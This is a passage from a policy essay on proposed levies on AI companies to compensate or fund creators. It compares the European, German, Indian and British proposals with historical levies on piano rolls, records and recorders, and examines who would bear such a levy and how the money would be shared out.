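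Adjustment help also conflicts with the incentive argument, so campaigners who use both to justify a levy want one fund to do opposite things. Money meant to ease the loss of a career should go to people who chose that career before AI, and it should end when they retire or find other work. To encourage new creative work, the levy should instead pay people to keep creating and should attract beginners. If it pays by output, it gives a 20-year-old who might have trained as a nurse a reason to become an illustrator.

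### Why artists first

Other workers are losing work too, not just illustrators. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reports that the software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI. An agent with rent to pay needs help as much as an illustrator does, but an AI levy for creators would take money from AI users and give the agent none.

A simple case in Costinot and Werning helps show what special treatment for one occupation implies. In this case, workers cannot leave their industry and the government does not tax income. The right amount of protection for an industry then depends on how much a drop in imports would raise its workers' pay, and on how much more the government values a dollar for those workers than a dollar for the average person. If the government values both equally, the right amount of protection is zero, however large the workers'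 losses. The main part of their analysis rules out such favouritism from the start, because it ranks outcomes by how well off people are, regardless of who they are.

If a government favors artists because many of them are poor, it should help poor cleaners as well. It could also favor artists because AI companies used their work or because later writers will build on it. Both may be good reasons, but neither concerns the difficulty of finding a new job. To address that difficulty, it makes more sense to help anyone who has lost work to AI. Costinot and Werning mention earlier research on paying workers who move to a new industry after imports displace them. Under certain conditions, such payments are enough to ensure that nobody loses from trade.

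Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas go further and argue that some layoffs are a net loss even to the businesses that make them. Displaced workers spend less, and most of the lost sales would have gone to other firms. Suppose a worker who earns $50,000 loses the job to AI and replaces 30 percent of that income. If the worker would have spent half of the missing $35,000 on the same industry's products, the industry loses $17,500 in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, the one that dismissed the worker loses only $1,750 of this. That firm will use AI even if it saves just $10,000, although the ten firms together end up $7,500 worse off.

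A tax of $15,750 on each automated job would make the firm bear the whole loss. This would correct a real inefficiency without protecting anyone, and the proceeds could pay for retraining. But the basic version of the model assumes that firm owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry. The model also fits mass layoffs much better than lost commissions. An advertising agency that stops hiring illustrators loses almost no sales, since illustrators rarely buy advertising campaigns. If the argument is right, it supports a tax on automation in general.

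### A model trained only on licensed works

One test of the replies is a hypothetical picture agency that trains a model only on photographs whose owners agreed to the training for a price. The model's pictures are as good and as cheap as those from any other company's model, and photographers lose as many commissions to it.

The complaint that AI companies take their rivals' work does not apply here, because the agency has paid for the photographers' work. The photographers may have had to accept a low price, as the detective novelists did in the earlier example, but the remedy for that is collective bargaining.

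The argument about new human work applies only in part. The agency will need new photographs for later models and can buy them, so no law is needed to make it pay for them. But it does not pay for what photographers learn from one another, and if its competition drives the most original photographers out of the profession, everyone who would have learned from them loses.

The other two replies still hold. Human photographs still sell for more than it costs to make another copy, so a switch to AI pictures can destroy value. A photographer who loses a career to this agency needs as much help as one who loses it to a company that took work without permission.

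A levy based on unpaid use should therefore exempt the agency, while a levy based on lost sales should not. The British scheme that Javanshir and colleagues propose is of the first kind, since a developer would pay nothing for works it had licensed directly from their owners. The German proposal, as tagesschau's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026) describes it, is of the second kind, so the agency would have to pay. The German proposal also most resembles the candlemakers' petition, because competition triggers the charge.

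### Foreign companies and domestic culture

Protectionism usually means protecting a country's own producers from foreign ones. Most of the largest AI companies are American or Chinese, and several proposed levies would spend the money in the country or region that imposes them. Under Mistral's plan, as described in ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, foreign and European companies alike would pay into a European fund. The German charge would apply to content generated in the EU wherever the company trained its model, according to KIberblick.

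Javanshir and colleagues state the national purpose most openly. They argue that Britain supplies creative work to AI systems that American companies control, and they want a "creative sovereignty levy" to sustain British creative industries. Companies that refused to pay could face fines, exclusion from government contracts and restrictions on their services in Britain. Javanshir and colleagues say this is not cultural protectionism, because the aim is to keep AI companies accountable for how they use British work. That argument defends the levy itself better than it defends spending the proceeds on British culture.

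A government has an extra temptation to tax foreign companies. Suppose a single foreign company controls the AI supply in the one-book market, has no running costs and earns $25,000 by charging 5,000 readers $5 each. A 20% levy on its revenue takes $5,000. The company keeps its price at $5, because the price that maximizes its revenue also maximizes the 80% it keeps. The country gains $5,000 at the expense of foreign shareholders, and the world as a whole gains nothing. If many foreign companies compete and already charge little more than their costs, they have to pass the levy on to the country's own readers.

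Treaties limit how far a government can favour its own authors. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, both require national treatment, which means that, with some exceptions, a member has to protect authors from other member countries as well as it protects its own. If a British levy pays for the use of copyright works, an American novelist whose books a developer used in training would have a strong claim to the same payment as a British novelist. The government could reply that the levy funds an arts subsidy, which it may reserve for its own citizens. But the more the payments look like an arts subsidy, the harder it becomes to justify the levy by pointing to the works that AI companies used.

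The dispute has already begun in Australia, where the government is considering statutory licences and other changes to copyright for AI. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents film, music, publishing and other rightsholders, told the prime minister in November that a fund for Australians would violate national treatment under the country's trade agreement with the United States, and that the proposals would conflict with TRIPS. The coalition has its own reasons to oppose a fund, because it wants AI companies to negotiate licences with its members. The government had also not yet published a draft law to check against the treaties.

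Paying foreign authors equally would avoid this objection and suit the incentive argument better, since British readers also want new American novels. But if foreigners had written 60 percent of the qualifying works, £60 million of a £100 million fund would go abroad. Each country would rather have the others pay, much as nineteenth-century American publishers were happy to print British novels without protecting their authors.

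The United States has also retaliated against taxes that fall mainly on its technology companies. In 2019 France introduced a 3 percent tax on the revenue of large digital businesses. The tax applied to French companies too, but few were big enough to owe it. The American government called the tax discriminatory and announced 25 percent tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods, but suspended them before they took effect. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a similar tax, and Canada dropped it within days.

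An AI levy with a high revenue threshold would invite the same accusation. The American government has already opposed a statutory licence for AI training that India was considering, under which AI companies would have paid for the works they used. The Digital Creators Coalition reports that India has not gone ahead with the licence, and that creators and technology companies also opposed it. If a government adopts a levy anyway, the cost may fall on its exporters in industries unrelated to AI or publishing.

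## Earlier levies on machines that copied or replaced creative work

Player pianos, records, tape recorders and digital recorders all let people hear music without paying everyone who used to earn money from it, and each led to a special payment.

| | What triggered payment | Who paid | Rate | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licence for piano rolls and records, from 1909 | Each copy of a song | Makers of rolls and records | 2 cents a copy | The owner of the song |
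| US musicians' fund, from 1943 | Each record sold | Record companies | About 0.7 to 2.5 percent of the price | Musicians hired for free concerts |
| German private copying levy, from 1965 | Sale of a recorder, and later of blank tape | Makers and importers | At first, up to 5 percent of the maker's price | Rightsholders, through collecting societies |
| US Audio Home Recording Act, from 1992 | Sale of a digital audio recorder or blank medium | Makers and importers | 2 percent on recorders, 3 percent on media | Record companies, performers, songwriters and music publishers |

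Only the musicians' fund paid people because they had lost work. The other three paid people whose work somebody had copied, or might copy.

### Player pianos

A player piano plays notes from holes in a paper roll. The Apollo company sold rolls of "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", two songs that White-Smith had published as sheet music. White-Smith sued because it feared the rolls would ruin its sheet-music sales, according to Cronin's *Musical Works in Dispute*. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled for Apollo. It held that a copy had to be a record "in intelligible notation", according to Rosenblatt and Singer's *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up* (2026). The rolls didn't qualify because nobody could read a tune from the holes.

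Congress changed the law with the 1909 Copyright Act, which gave composers a right over mechanical copies of their songs. But once an owner had let one company reproduce a song, any other company could do so for two cents a copy. Congress set this limit largely because of the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos. Aeolian had signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers in case the courts or Congress recognised such a right, and legislators feared that the company would control most popular music.

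A song that sold 100,000 rolls brought in $2,000, about four years' wages for a factory worker, though songwriters usually had to share this with their publishers. A song that sold twice as many rolls earned twice as much, so the licence rewarded new work in much the same way as ordinary copyright. Nobody appears to have measured whether the licence led to more songs.

Congress left the mechanical royalty at two cents a song from 1909 until 1978, by which time prices had risen more than sixfold. The rate now rises with inflation. For CDs, vinyl and downloads, it is 13.1 cents a song in 2026 (RAIN News, *CRB raises mechanical royalty for music creators*) and will be 13.6 cents in 2027 (The Trichordist, *2027 Mechanical Royalty Rate Rises to 13.6 Cents*). Two cents in 1909 would be worth roughly 70 cents today, so the rate has never regained its original value.

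The licence earned songwriters two cents for each new roll but gave performers nothing, even when a hotel replaced its pianist with a player piano.

### Records and the musicians they replaced

*The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) reports that by the early 1940s, American radio stations gave nearly three-quarters of their airtime to music, less than half of it live. Jukeboxes were replacing bands in bars and dance halls. Performers had no federal copyright in their recordings, and after a 1940 court ruling they could not stop a station from broadcasting records it had bought. But almost every professional instrumentalist belonged to the American Federation of Musicians, so the union could cut off the supply of new records, which its president, James Petrillo, did in August 1942.

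In February 1943 the American Federation of Musicians proposed that record companies pay a fee on each record into a fund to reduce unemployment among musicians. The companies refused to pay for the benefit of musicians they had never employed. In a Gallup poll, 73 percent of people wanted the government to take legal action to stop James Petrillo, the union's president. A government panel doubted that radio had displaced live music at all.

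The companies could hold out for a while because they had stockpiled recordings and could still record singers, who did not belong to the union. But they had no new songs with a band. Decca gave in first, in September 1943, and was soon recording almost all the new tunes. The violinist Jascha Heifetz ended an exclusive arrangement with RCA Victor and signed with Decca, and other artists seemed likely to follow. RCA Victor and Columbia settled in November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began.

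About 600 companies eventually signed the contracts, which set a fee ranging from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a $2 record. The fee worked like a levy, though it was not strictly one because it was set by contract. It raised about $4.5 million on records made through 1947. The union spent the money on nearly 19,000 free performances, most often dances for teenagers.

The fee was a poor match for the jobs musicians had lost. Leiter estimates that 80 percent of records went to homes, 19 percent to jukeboxes and 1 percent to radio stations. The fund received only a cent or two for a record, even if a station played it hundreds of times. The companies also owed 3 percent of their revenue from special recordings they rented to stations, but this brought in very little. Most of the money therefore came from records for home listening, which the union had never opposed.

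The benefit to each musician was also small. The first allocation gave most local branches $10.43 per member, when a musician earned $41.25 for a three-hour recording session. Some members complained that their branches hired favourites instead of the unemployed.

In 1947 the Taft-Hartley Act barred employers from paying money to unions, with a few exceptions that did not cover this fund. The musicians stopped recording again for most of 1948. To end this second ban, the companies agreed to pay an independent trustee, who would hire instrumentalists, including those who didn't belong to the union or had never made a record, to play free public concerts. This became the Music Performance Trust Fund.

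Shareholders in the record companies later challenged the arrangement, but a federal court in New York upheld it in *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum* (1959). The court found that the companies had contributed more than $23 million over ten years. The trustee had made over 1.35 million payments to musicians, averaging about $12 each, and administration had taken about 8 percent of the money spent.

In 1956 Hollywood musicians objected that when a studio released a film to television, the extra payment went to the trust fund and not to the musicians who had played on the film, Broadcasting Telecasting reported. A group of them sued the union for $15 million, according to Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016). The union later negotiated separate funds for musicians who had played on recordings. An AI levy to compensate for lost sales could divide creators in the same way if illustrators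 whose pictures trained a model had to share the money with illustrators whose pictures did not.

The Music Performance Trust Fund still exists but is much smaller in real terms. Variety's *Music Trust Fund Allocations Soaring* (1956) reported that it planned to allocate nearly $4 million for the year to June 1957, roughly $45 million in 2025 prices. Its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows about $4.6 million in grants for 4,728 performances, with salaries and other costs taking 21 percent of spending. Record companies' payments are now based partly on streaming revenue, and three companies supply 97 percent of the contributions.

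The fund has paid for live music, but there is no evidence that it led anyone to compose more. A band playing in a park could earn the same fee for 20-year-old dance tunes as for new music.

### Private copying in Europe

Tape recorders let people copy music at home. West Germany's highest civil court held in 1955 that this infringed copyright. GEMA, the collecting society for composers, then tried to make shops report the names of people who bought recorders, but the court refused in 1964 because enforcement would have intruded on people's homes. The Copyright Act of 1965 allowed home copying and instead charged the makers of recorders a levy, which only a collecting society could claim. Germany extended the levy to blank tape in 1985, and many other European countries introduced levies of their own.

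Since 2001 a European directive has let member states permit private copying only if rightsholders receive "fair compensation". In a Spanish case that tested what this meant, the collecting society SGAE claimed about €17,000 in levies from Padawan, a company that sold blank discs and MP3 players, according to the summary in Telif Akademi's *Judgment of the Court of 21 October 2010, C-467/08, Padawan SL*. Padawan objected that Spain charged the levy on every disc, including those that businesses bought for their own records.

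The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that a country must calculate its levy on private copying from the harm that permitted copying does to authors (Stanford CIS, 2010). Countries may charge the seller, who can pass the cost on to buyers, but they may not charge the levy indiscriminately on equipment that businesses buy for purposes clearly unrelated to private copying. The court let countries presume that individuals use a device for everything it can do, so a person who buys a blank disc to store family photographs still pays.

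Suppose 100,000 people each buy a music player. Each copies 200 songs from CDs they own and another 20 that they would otherwise have bought for 50 cents apiece. If harm means lost sales, it is €10 per player, or €1 million in total. The 200 songs copied from CDs replace no sales. If the owners take up streaming and stop copying, the harm falls to zero. In a later case about memory cards for mobile phones, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that countries need not require payment where the harm is minimal, according to *A landmark decision from the CJEU on private copying levies?* (2015).

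Now suppose the players compose their own songs, and songwriters lose the same €1 million because people listen to those instead. Under the Padawan rule the makers would owe nothing, because the rule counts only income lost to private copying, and no one has made a private copy.

Spain abolished its private copying levy at the end of 2011 and instead paid rightsholders about €5 million a year from the state budget, a small fraction of what the levy had raised. In 2016 the Court of Justice rejected this scheme too, because it did not ensure that people who made private copies bore the cost. Companies, which had no right to make private copies, were helping to pay through their taxes. Spain restored the levy in 2017. The drop in payments supports Kremer's worry, from the history of patent buyouts, that a government may cut payments once they come out of its own budget.

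In the early 2020s, France's private copying levy added up to €14 to the price of a new smartphone and raised more than €200 million a year. French law sets aside a quarter of the money for cultural projects, including new works, live performance and training for artists. This is the clearest case of a copying levy that pays for new work directly. But a list of the projects it supported cannot show how many would have gone ahead without it.

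The rest goes to rightsholders, largely according to sales, broadcasts and surveys of what people copy. Creators of popular work therefore receive the most, and much of the money is for existing work. Britain has never had such a levy and has one of the world's largest music industries. No one seems to have found a better comparison, but it is weak evidence because British musicians can sell to the whole English-speaking world.

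### The Audio Home Recording Act

American record companies wanted a levy on home taping too. Bills introduced in 1982 would have legalized home taping in return for charges of up to 25 percent of a tape recorder's wholesale price. A levy on blank tape would have raised the price of a good 90-minute cassette by about 30 percent. Rosenblatt and Singer report that opposition from the electronics industry defeated the bills.

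The industry tried again after Sony introduced Digital Audio Tape in 1987, because digital copies lose no quality. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 protected people from lawsuits for copying music for themselves on the new recorders. In return, makers and importers had to pay 2 percent of the wholesale price of each recorder, up to $8 for most models, and 3 percent on blank digital media.

The law also set how the levy was divided. On a recorder with a wholesale price of $300, the levy was $6. Record companies received $2.30, featured performers $1.54, and songwriters and music publishers $1 each. Session musicians and backing singers shared the remaining 16 cents. Within each group, a claimant's share depended mainly on sales of their recordings or songs, with airplay also counting for songs. Musicians who had lost all their engagements to recorded music could claim nothing if they had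 never made a record or written a song.

The levy soon applied to few of the products people used to copy music. Few consumers bought digital tape recorders, and the law did not cover general-purpose computers, which became the usual way to copy music. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that the law also did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, because it copied songs from a computer's hard drive. Another court ruled similarly in 2020 on car stereos that copied CDs onto a built-in drive.

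Makers and importers paid $3.7 million for 2001, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Financial Statement for Compulsory Licenses*. Americans bought about $13.7 billion of recorded music that year, so the levy equaled 27 cents for every $1,000 of sales. Operating costs took about 2 percent of the royalties. But the Copyright Royalty Board (2017) announced that the royalties for 2016 were too small to cover the cost of distributing them, and it stopped accepting filings about how to divide them. Even at its height, the levy was too small to affect many people's decisions about making music, and there is no evidence that it did.

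### The file-sharing levies that nobody adopted

After Napster, two American law professors proposed levies with a much broader base. Neil Netanel's *Impose a Noncommercial Use Levy to Allow Free Peer-to-Peer File Sharing* (2003) would have let people share files freely for noncommercial purposes. In return, sellers would have paid about 4 percent on products and services that file sharing made more valuable, such as internet access, music players and blank discs. William Fisher's *Promises to Keep* (2004) proposed taxing similar products and paying creators according to how often people listened to or watched their work. Both plans paid for copying and use, so a musician whose recordings nobody played would have received nothing. Record and film companies preferred to keep control of their work, sue infringers and license services such as iTunes. Internet providers and device makers did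 not want to collect the money, and households that shared no files would have had to pay as well. France's National Assembly voted for a similar scheme, a licence covering file sharing, in December 2005 but reversed the vote three months later. Waldfogel's figures show that the supply of new music kept growing without any of these levies, so they were not needed to sustain it, at least for recorded music.

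### Why legislators paid for copying

A legislature can levy copying by charging for each piano roll, recorder or blank disc, and divide the money according to sales or airplay. Lost work is harder to count because it depends on what would have happened without the machine, for example how many bands a dance hall would have hired if it had no jukebox.

The musicians' union did not have to prove how many jobs its members had lost, because they could refuse to record. Orchestras and famous bands gave up recording income for two years, with few complaints, partly to help members who had never made a record. The refusal worked because the record companies needed new songs and had no one else to play them. Authors and illustrators have no union that could organize a similar refusal, and if one novelist won't sell to an AI developer, another usually will. A payment for displacement by AI would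 probably have to be required by law, and none of the three laws above was written for that purpose.

Even the union divided its first fund by branch membership, without trying to measure displacement. A branch whose members had kept all their work received as much per member as a branch of similar size where radio had put half the members out of a job.

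## How the proposed AI levies would be charged and shared out

Premise 5 is that a levy restores the incentive to create at a lower cost than the alternatives. None of the AI levies described here had become law by early December 2026, so this section can examine only their designs. Some would charge for a model's output, and others would take a share of what its owner earns.

### Charging for output

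Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, describes a charge on output. The company that offers an AI service, and possibly its customers too, would pay when the service generates literary or artistic content. Output would qualify if copyright would protect the same work made by a person. A short story would usually qualify, but a list of train times would not. A collecting society would receive the money and arrange for it to be divided among authors and other rightsholders.

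The test is whether output looks original, regardless of whether a creator loses a sale. A birthday poem that a man generates for his granddaughter may pass even though he would never have hired a poet, while a plain one-letter logo that replaces a designer's $200 job may fail.

Copyright does not cover ideas or style, so Senftleben suggests three other legal grounds for the charge. First, living authors and performers could collectively charge for the use of the common stock of styles and forms, which they maintain and develop. Second, the law could give them a right to be paid, but not to forbid the use, whenever a prompt makes a model draw on what it learned from human works. Third, legislators could rely on the three-step test, which limits exceptions to copyright. On Senftleben's reading, AI competition can harm authors unreasonably under this test, and a payment can reduce the harm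 to an acceptable level.

The justification for a levy affects who pays and who benefits. If the levy is a charge for using the common stock, a developer that trained only on out-of-copyright novels would still owe money. Living creators would have the claim to that money, whereas copyright pays an author's heirs for 70 years after the author's death.

### What *GEMA v. Suno* changes

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued the American company Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno's model turns a typed request into a finished recording. The company had trained it in the United States on millions of complete recordings, and had bypassed YouTube's download protection to get the six songs.

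In its judgment of 31 July (LG München I, 2026), the Munich regional court ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training in the United States and storing them in its model in Germany. It also barred Suno from making the songs available through its service in Germany and from producing altered versions, and held it liable for damages on four of the songs. Suno disagrees with the ruling and may appeal.

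The German justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, used the case to argue for a charge on AI output. According to KIberblick, she said the court had applied American law to the training in America, so a European rule covering only training would not reach far enough. When a model generates a song in the EU, EU law applies no matter where the company trained the model.

With an output charge, songwriters also don't have to prove that a model used their work. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed the original lyrics, the title and a musical style into Suno, and repeated the same request 176 times for one song. GEMA says it then chose the results that showed the copying most clearly. A songwriter whose songs are never reproduced so recognisably may have no evidence to show a court, even if Suno used every song they ever wrote.

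The judgment does little about displacement. If Suno removed the six songs from its model, it could still sell as many new songs as before. Developers copy works during training, but creators lose sales later, when the model may be copying nothing. An output charge applies when the loss occurs. But GEMA won under existing law against a company that had trained its model abroad, so a levy may be unnecessary for songs that a model has memorised.

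### Germany's proposal and the EU timetable

On 27 November 2026 the news agency dpa reported that the German government had proposed an output charge to the European Commission, though the government had not published the document. MusikWoche's *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (2026) reports that AI services would pay when they generate content that competes with human works, and that collecting societies would distribute the money. Only rightsholders who let developers train on their works for free would receive a share. Those who refused could still negotiate a licence, as Warner Music has with Suno and Universal Music has with Udio, another song generator.

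The levy is therefore charged because AI competes with creators, but it is paid out, in effect, as a fee for permission to train. Suppose two songwriters each lose €5,000 a year to AI songs. One leaves her songs open to training and receives €100. The other refuses and receives nothing, even though the AI companies have paid the levy on the songs that replaced his.

Collecting societies had already suggested similar schemes. GEMA (2026) told the German parliament in February that the law must cover both training and output, because AI content increasingly competes with human work. KIberblick points out that the societies would gain a new source of money to administer and deduct their costs from it.

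The EU has not decided on any of this. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament called for new rules (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright*, 2026), but the vote did not bind the Commission. The Commission then ran a consultation, which closed on 3 November. It also covered pirated broadcasts, payments to performers and scientific research (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). On 20 November Germany and 14 other member states, including France, Poland and Spain, asked for a legislative proposal soon (Hesse, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2026). Their request does not mean they support the German charge.

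In the second quarter of 2027, the Commission plans to propose a package that touches on copyright. Parliament and the national governments would then have to agree on it, so an EU levy is unlikely to start before 2028.

### A share of revenue in return for access

Under current EU law, developers may generally copy publicly accessible works for training unless the owner has opted out by reserving the right. Arthur Mensch of Mistral wants his levy on revenue to end the uncertainty of this system. In return, the law would protect providers from liability for training on material accessible online, according to Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe*. Some accounts put the rate at 1 to 1.5 percent of European revenue, while Tech.eu cites a report of 1 to 5 percent that Mistral did not confirm.

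The protection could be worth more to AI companies than the levy costs them. At 1 percent, a company with €10 billion in European revenue would pay €100 million a year. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one American lawsuit over pirated books. A European law would not have covered that case, but the settlement suggests how much legal certainty is worth. Creators who accepted the levy would be giving up claims whose value is uncertain and possibly much greater than the levy.

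Open Future, a European think tank, developed the idea in more detail in November. Its *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes charging companies a percentage of their EU revenue from selling access to models trained on publicly available content, wherever the company has its headquarters or trained the model. Owners could no longer opt out of training on public content, but they could put their work behind a paywall and license it. Most of the money would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, and a fixed share would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

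Open Future has not proposed a rate or said how large the shares should be. It consulted Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, but says the proposal is its own.

The design leaves out AI search tools that summarise articles, although they reduce visits to news sites. The German government wants the Commission to examine that problem separately.

Keller's earlier paper, *Beyond AI and copyright*, proposed a levy outside copyright law to support everyone who sustains public knowledge. Keller's new version gives rightsholders a legal claim to payment. *Key Issues* (2026), by Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, is closer to the earlier proposal. It calls for a levy to support open information in general, with no right to payment for individual rightsholders.

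### India, Australia and Britain

India's version is a statutory licence, proposed in a government working paper of December 2025. Developers could train on works they had lawfully obtained, and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay according to their revenue. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* notes that the money would go through collecting societies to registered rightsholders and that the proposal overlooks open projects such as Wikipedia. As of November 2026, India had not gone ahead with the licence.

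In October 2025 the Australian government ruled out a copyright exception that would let developers train AI models on copyrighted work for free. It said it would consider either introducing a paid collective licence under the Copyright Act or continuing to rely on voluntary deals. A year later it had not published a draft law.

The University of Southampton's *Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief* proposes that the government make the sale of AI in Britain conditional on a compulsory licence, a trust to handle the money, disclosure of training data and a body to audit it.

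| | What triggers payment | Base and rate | Who receives the money | What AI companies get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senftleben | Output that copyright would protect if a person had made it | Not set | Authors and other rightsholders | Free training in some versions |
| Germany | Output in the EU that competes with human works | None reported | Rightsholders who allow free training | Use of those rightsholders' works |
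| Mistral | Selling AI models or services in Europe | Revenue; 1 to 1.5 or 1 to 5 percent reported | A fund for new content and culture | Protection from liability for training |
| Open Future | Selling access in the EU to models trained on public content | EU revenue from access; no rate set | Creators, rightsholders, libraries and open projects | Training on public content without opt-outs |
| India | Earning revenue from a model trained on protected works | Revenue; no rate set | Registered rightsholders | A licence to train |

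### Counting songs or counting revenue

The amount a levy collects can depend heavily on whether it is charged on revenue or per song. According to the Munich judgment, a Suno subscription of $10 a month covers 500 songs, or 2 cents a song. A levy of 1 percent of revenue would take 10 cents a month from that subscription, while a charge of one cent a song would take up to $5, half the price.

A charge per song would also apply to Suno's free plan, which lets people make ten songs a day, so Suno would probably end that plan. The charge would apply even to songs nobody keeps. Suno produces two recordings for each request, so GEMA's 176 requests for one song would have produced 352 recordings and a bill of $3.52.

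Revenue is easier to count, but one subscription to a general chatbot may cover bedtime stories, tax questions and spreadsheets. A levy on all subscription revenue would charge accountants as well as people who have stopped buying novels. Limiting the levy to revenue from uses that compete with human work would require someone to estimate that share.

### How far the money goes

If AI companies earn €10 billion a year in Europe, a 1 percent levy raises €100 million, or €100 each for a million creators before costs. If collecting societies keep 10 percent, libraries and open projects get a quarter of the rest, and authors and publishers split the remainder equally, each creator receives about €34.

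A 1 percent levy on AI companies' revenue could not replace the losses that some campaigners predict. CISAC forecasts €22 billion in lost income worldwide over five years, an average of €4.4 billion a year. AI companies would need €440 billion in yearly revenue for the levy to cover that. The forecast may be much too high, but covering even a tenth of the predicted loss would take €44 billion in yearly revenue.

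### Who bears the charge

The company that pays the levy into the fund can pass some of the cost on to its users. How much it can pass on depends on the elasticities of supply and demand, which measure the percentage change in the quantity offered or bought when the price changes by 1 percent.

Suppose a levy of t on each AI picture raises the price that users pay by a. Sellers then keep t − a less than before. Let D be the demand elasticity, ignoring its minus sign, and S the supply elasticity. For small changes, users cut their purchases in proportion to D × a, and sellers cut the number they offer in proportion to S × (t − a). The market balances when the two cuts are equal:

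D × a = S × (t − a)

a / t = S / (S + D)

If S is 3 and D is 1, users bear three-quarters of the levy. With a levy of 4 cents a picture, the price rises by 3 cents and sellers absorb 1 cent.

If competing companies can rent as much computing power as they want at a steady price, S is very large and users bear nearly all of the charge. KIberblick predicts that a charge would end up in prices, for this reason or a similar one. The formula does not apply to a company without close competitors, which may absorb more of a charge on its revenue, as the foreign monopolist did in the one-book market.

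A low levy turns some users away, but this does very little harm. Suppose people buy a billion AI pictures a year at 10 cents each, just enough to cover the cost of making them, and D is 1.

| Levy | Fewer pictures sold | Money raised | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (0.1 cents) | 10 million | €990,000 | €5,000 |
| 10 percent (1 cent) | 100 million | €9 million | €500,000 |

The levy in the second row is ten times higher, and the deadweight loss is 100 times higher. The loss would be larger if AI companies charged well above their running costs to pay for training, because each lost sale would then waste more. At 1 percent, administration is a much bigger expense than the deadweight loss. The musicians' fund in the United States spent about 8 percent of its money on administration in the 1950s, and the same share here would be roughly €79,000. The objection that a levy makes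 AI too expensive is therefore weak at the rates under discussion. It matters more whether the money leads people to make work they would not have made anyway.

### New work or old work

A levy encourages creation only if people expect to receive more by creating more. Mistral's fund is the only one in the table meant specifically for new content. The Indian licence pays for the use of works in training, and most of those works already exist. Under the German proposal, an heir who owns 500 old songs and writes none could apparently collect as long as developers are allowed to train on them. Senftleben leaves the division of the money to collecting societies, which would have to decide whether a novelist who retired in 2010 gets the same as one who published last month.

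In slides for a Munich symposium on payment for AI, Drexl (2025), of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, argues that anyone who wants to promote AI must promote human creativity, because developers need it as an input. If so, a fund should favour paying for new works over existing ones. It should also charge any developer that needs new material, even one whose product takes no sales from anyone. Drexl adds that AI output cannot substitute for human works. If buyers agreed, there would be no displacement to pay for, though he may mean only that developers can't train on AI output instead.

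Paying for new work from a fixed fund creates its own problem. Suppose €100 million pays for a million new works a year, at €100 each. A writer who produces two instead of one gets almost €200. If everyone does the same, each work earns €50 and every writer is back at €100. The public gets twice as many works, but writers do twice the work for the same money, and many will stop bothering. Under the old piano-roll licence, by contrast, total payments grew with sales.

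### Who counts as a creator

A fund that paid per work would also attract people who do very little creative work. At its April 2026 rate, Deezer receives about 62 million tracks a year, nearly half of them AI-generated. A €100 million fund split equally among all 62 million would pay about €1.60 a track, while a Suno subscriber can make one for 2 cents.

Purely AI-generated content normally has no copyright owner, as Senftleben notes, so nobody should be able to claim a share of the levy for it. But the collecting society would have to recognise such content, and detectors are less reliable once a person has revised the output. Many works also fall between purely human and purely AI-generated, because an author may use AI for anything from checking a plot for errors to generating whole chapters.

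If a fund excluded every author who uses AI, it would deny help to those who are adapting and reward those who lie about it. Including them all would give some of the money to the authors whose cheap books are taking sales from the rest. Dividing the money by readership or listening would avoid most of these problems, since few people choose AI tracks. But the largest payments would go to creators who are already popular, and bots can imitate listeners. A fund could limit how much goes to popular creators by counting only works from the past few years and capping what any one person receives.

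### Authors or publishers

Money paid to a publisher may not reach the author. Senftleben describes several ways this can happen with licence fees. An author who sold all rights for a single payment may have no contractual claim to anything more. A publisher may call its deal with an AI company a data supply contract and argue that its duty to share licence income does not apply. Authors often have a legal right to fair payment but don't enforce it because they fear that producers will stop hiring them.

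Open Future would reserve a guaranteed share for authors and performers, and would not let them waive their claim to payment. Without that rule, a publisher could make a waiver a condition of every contract. But a publisher that knows an author will receive €100 from the fund may respond by offering €4,900 for a book instead of €5,000.

Levy money paid to publishers could also help authors by raising advances, as Britain's longer copyright seems to have done after 1814. Only authors who have yet to sign would benefit, so an illustrator who sold a picture outright in 2015 would gain nothing.

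Senftleben's preferred compromise lets authors compare what they would earn from the levy with what they would earn from licensing. Every member of a collecting society would receive a basic payment from the output levy, but could give it up to negotiate a licence or to keep their work out of training. An author would also lose the basic payment if their publisher licensed the book. If that payment were €100 and the publisher's licence brought the author €50, the author would have evidence that the publisher had made a poor deal or was passing on too little of the money.

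### Code and open models

Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, but the proposals barely address them. KIberblick calls it completely unclear whether generated code would count as competing content under the German plan. EU law protects computer programs as literary works, so Senftleben's test, taken literally, would cover much generated code.

A levy on AI revenue would apply to coding tools unless they were exempted. If coding tools earned 40 percent of AI revenue, they would contribute €40 million of a €100 million fund. Collecting societies mostly represent writers, composers, artists and performers, so programmers whose published code was used to train the models might receive almost nothing. Exempting coding tools would avoid this mismatch, but it would shrink the fund and favour companies that sell programming tools over those that sell songs.

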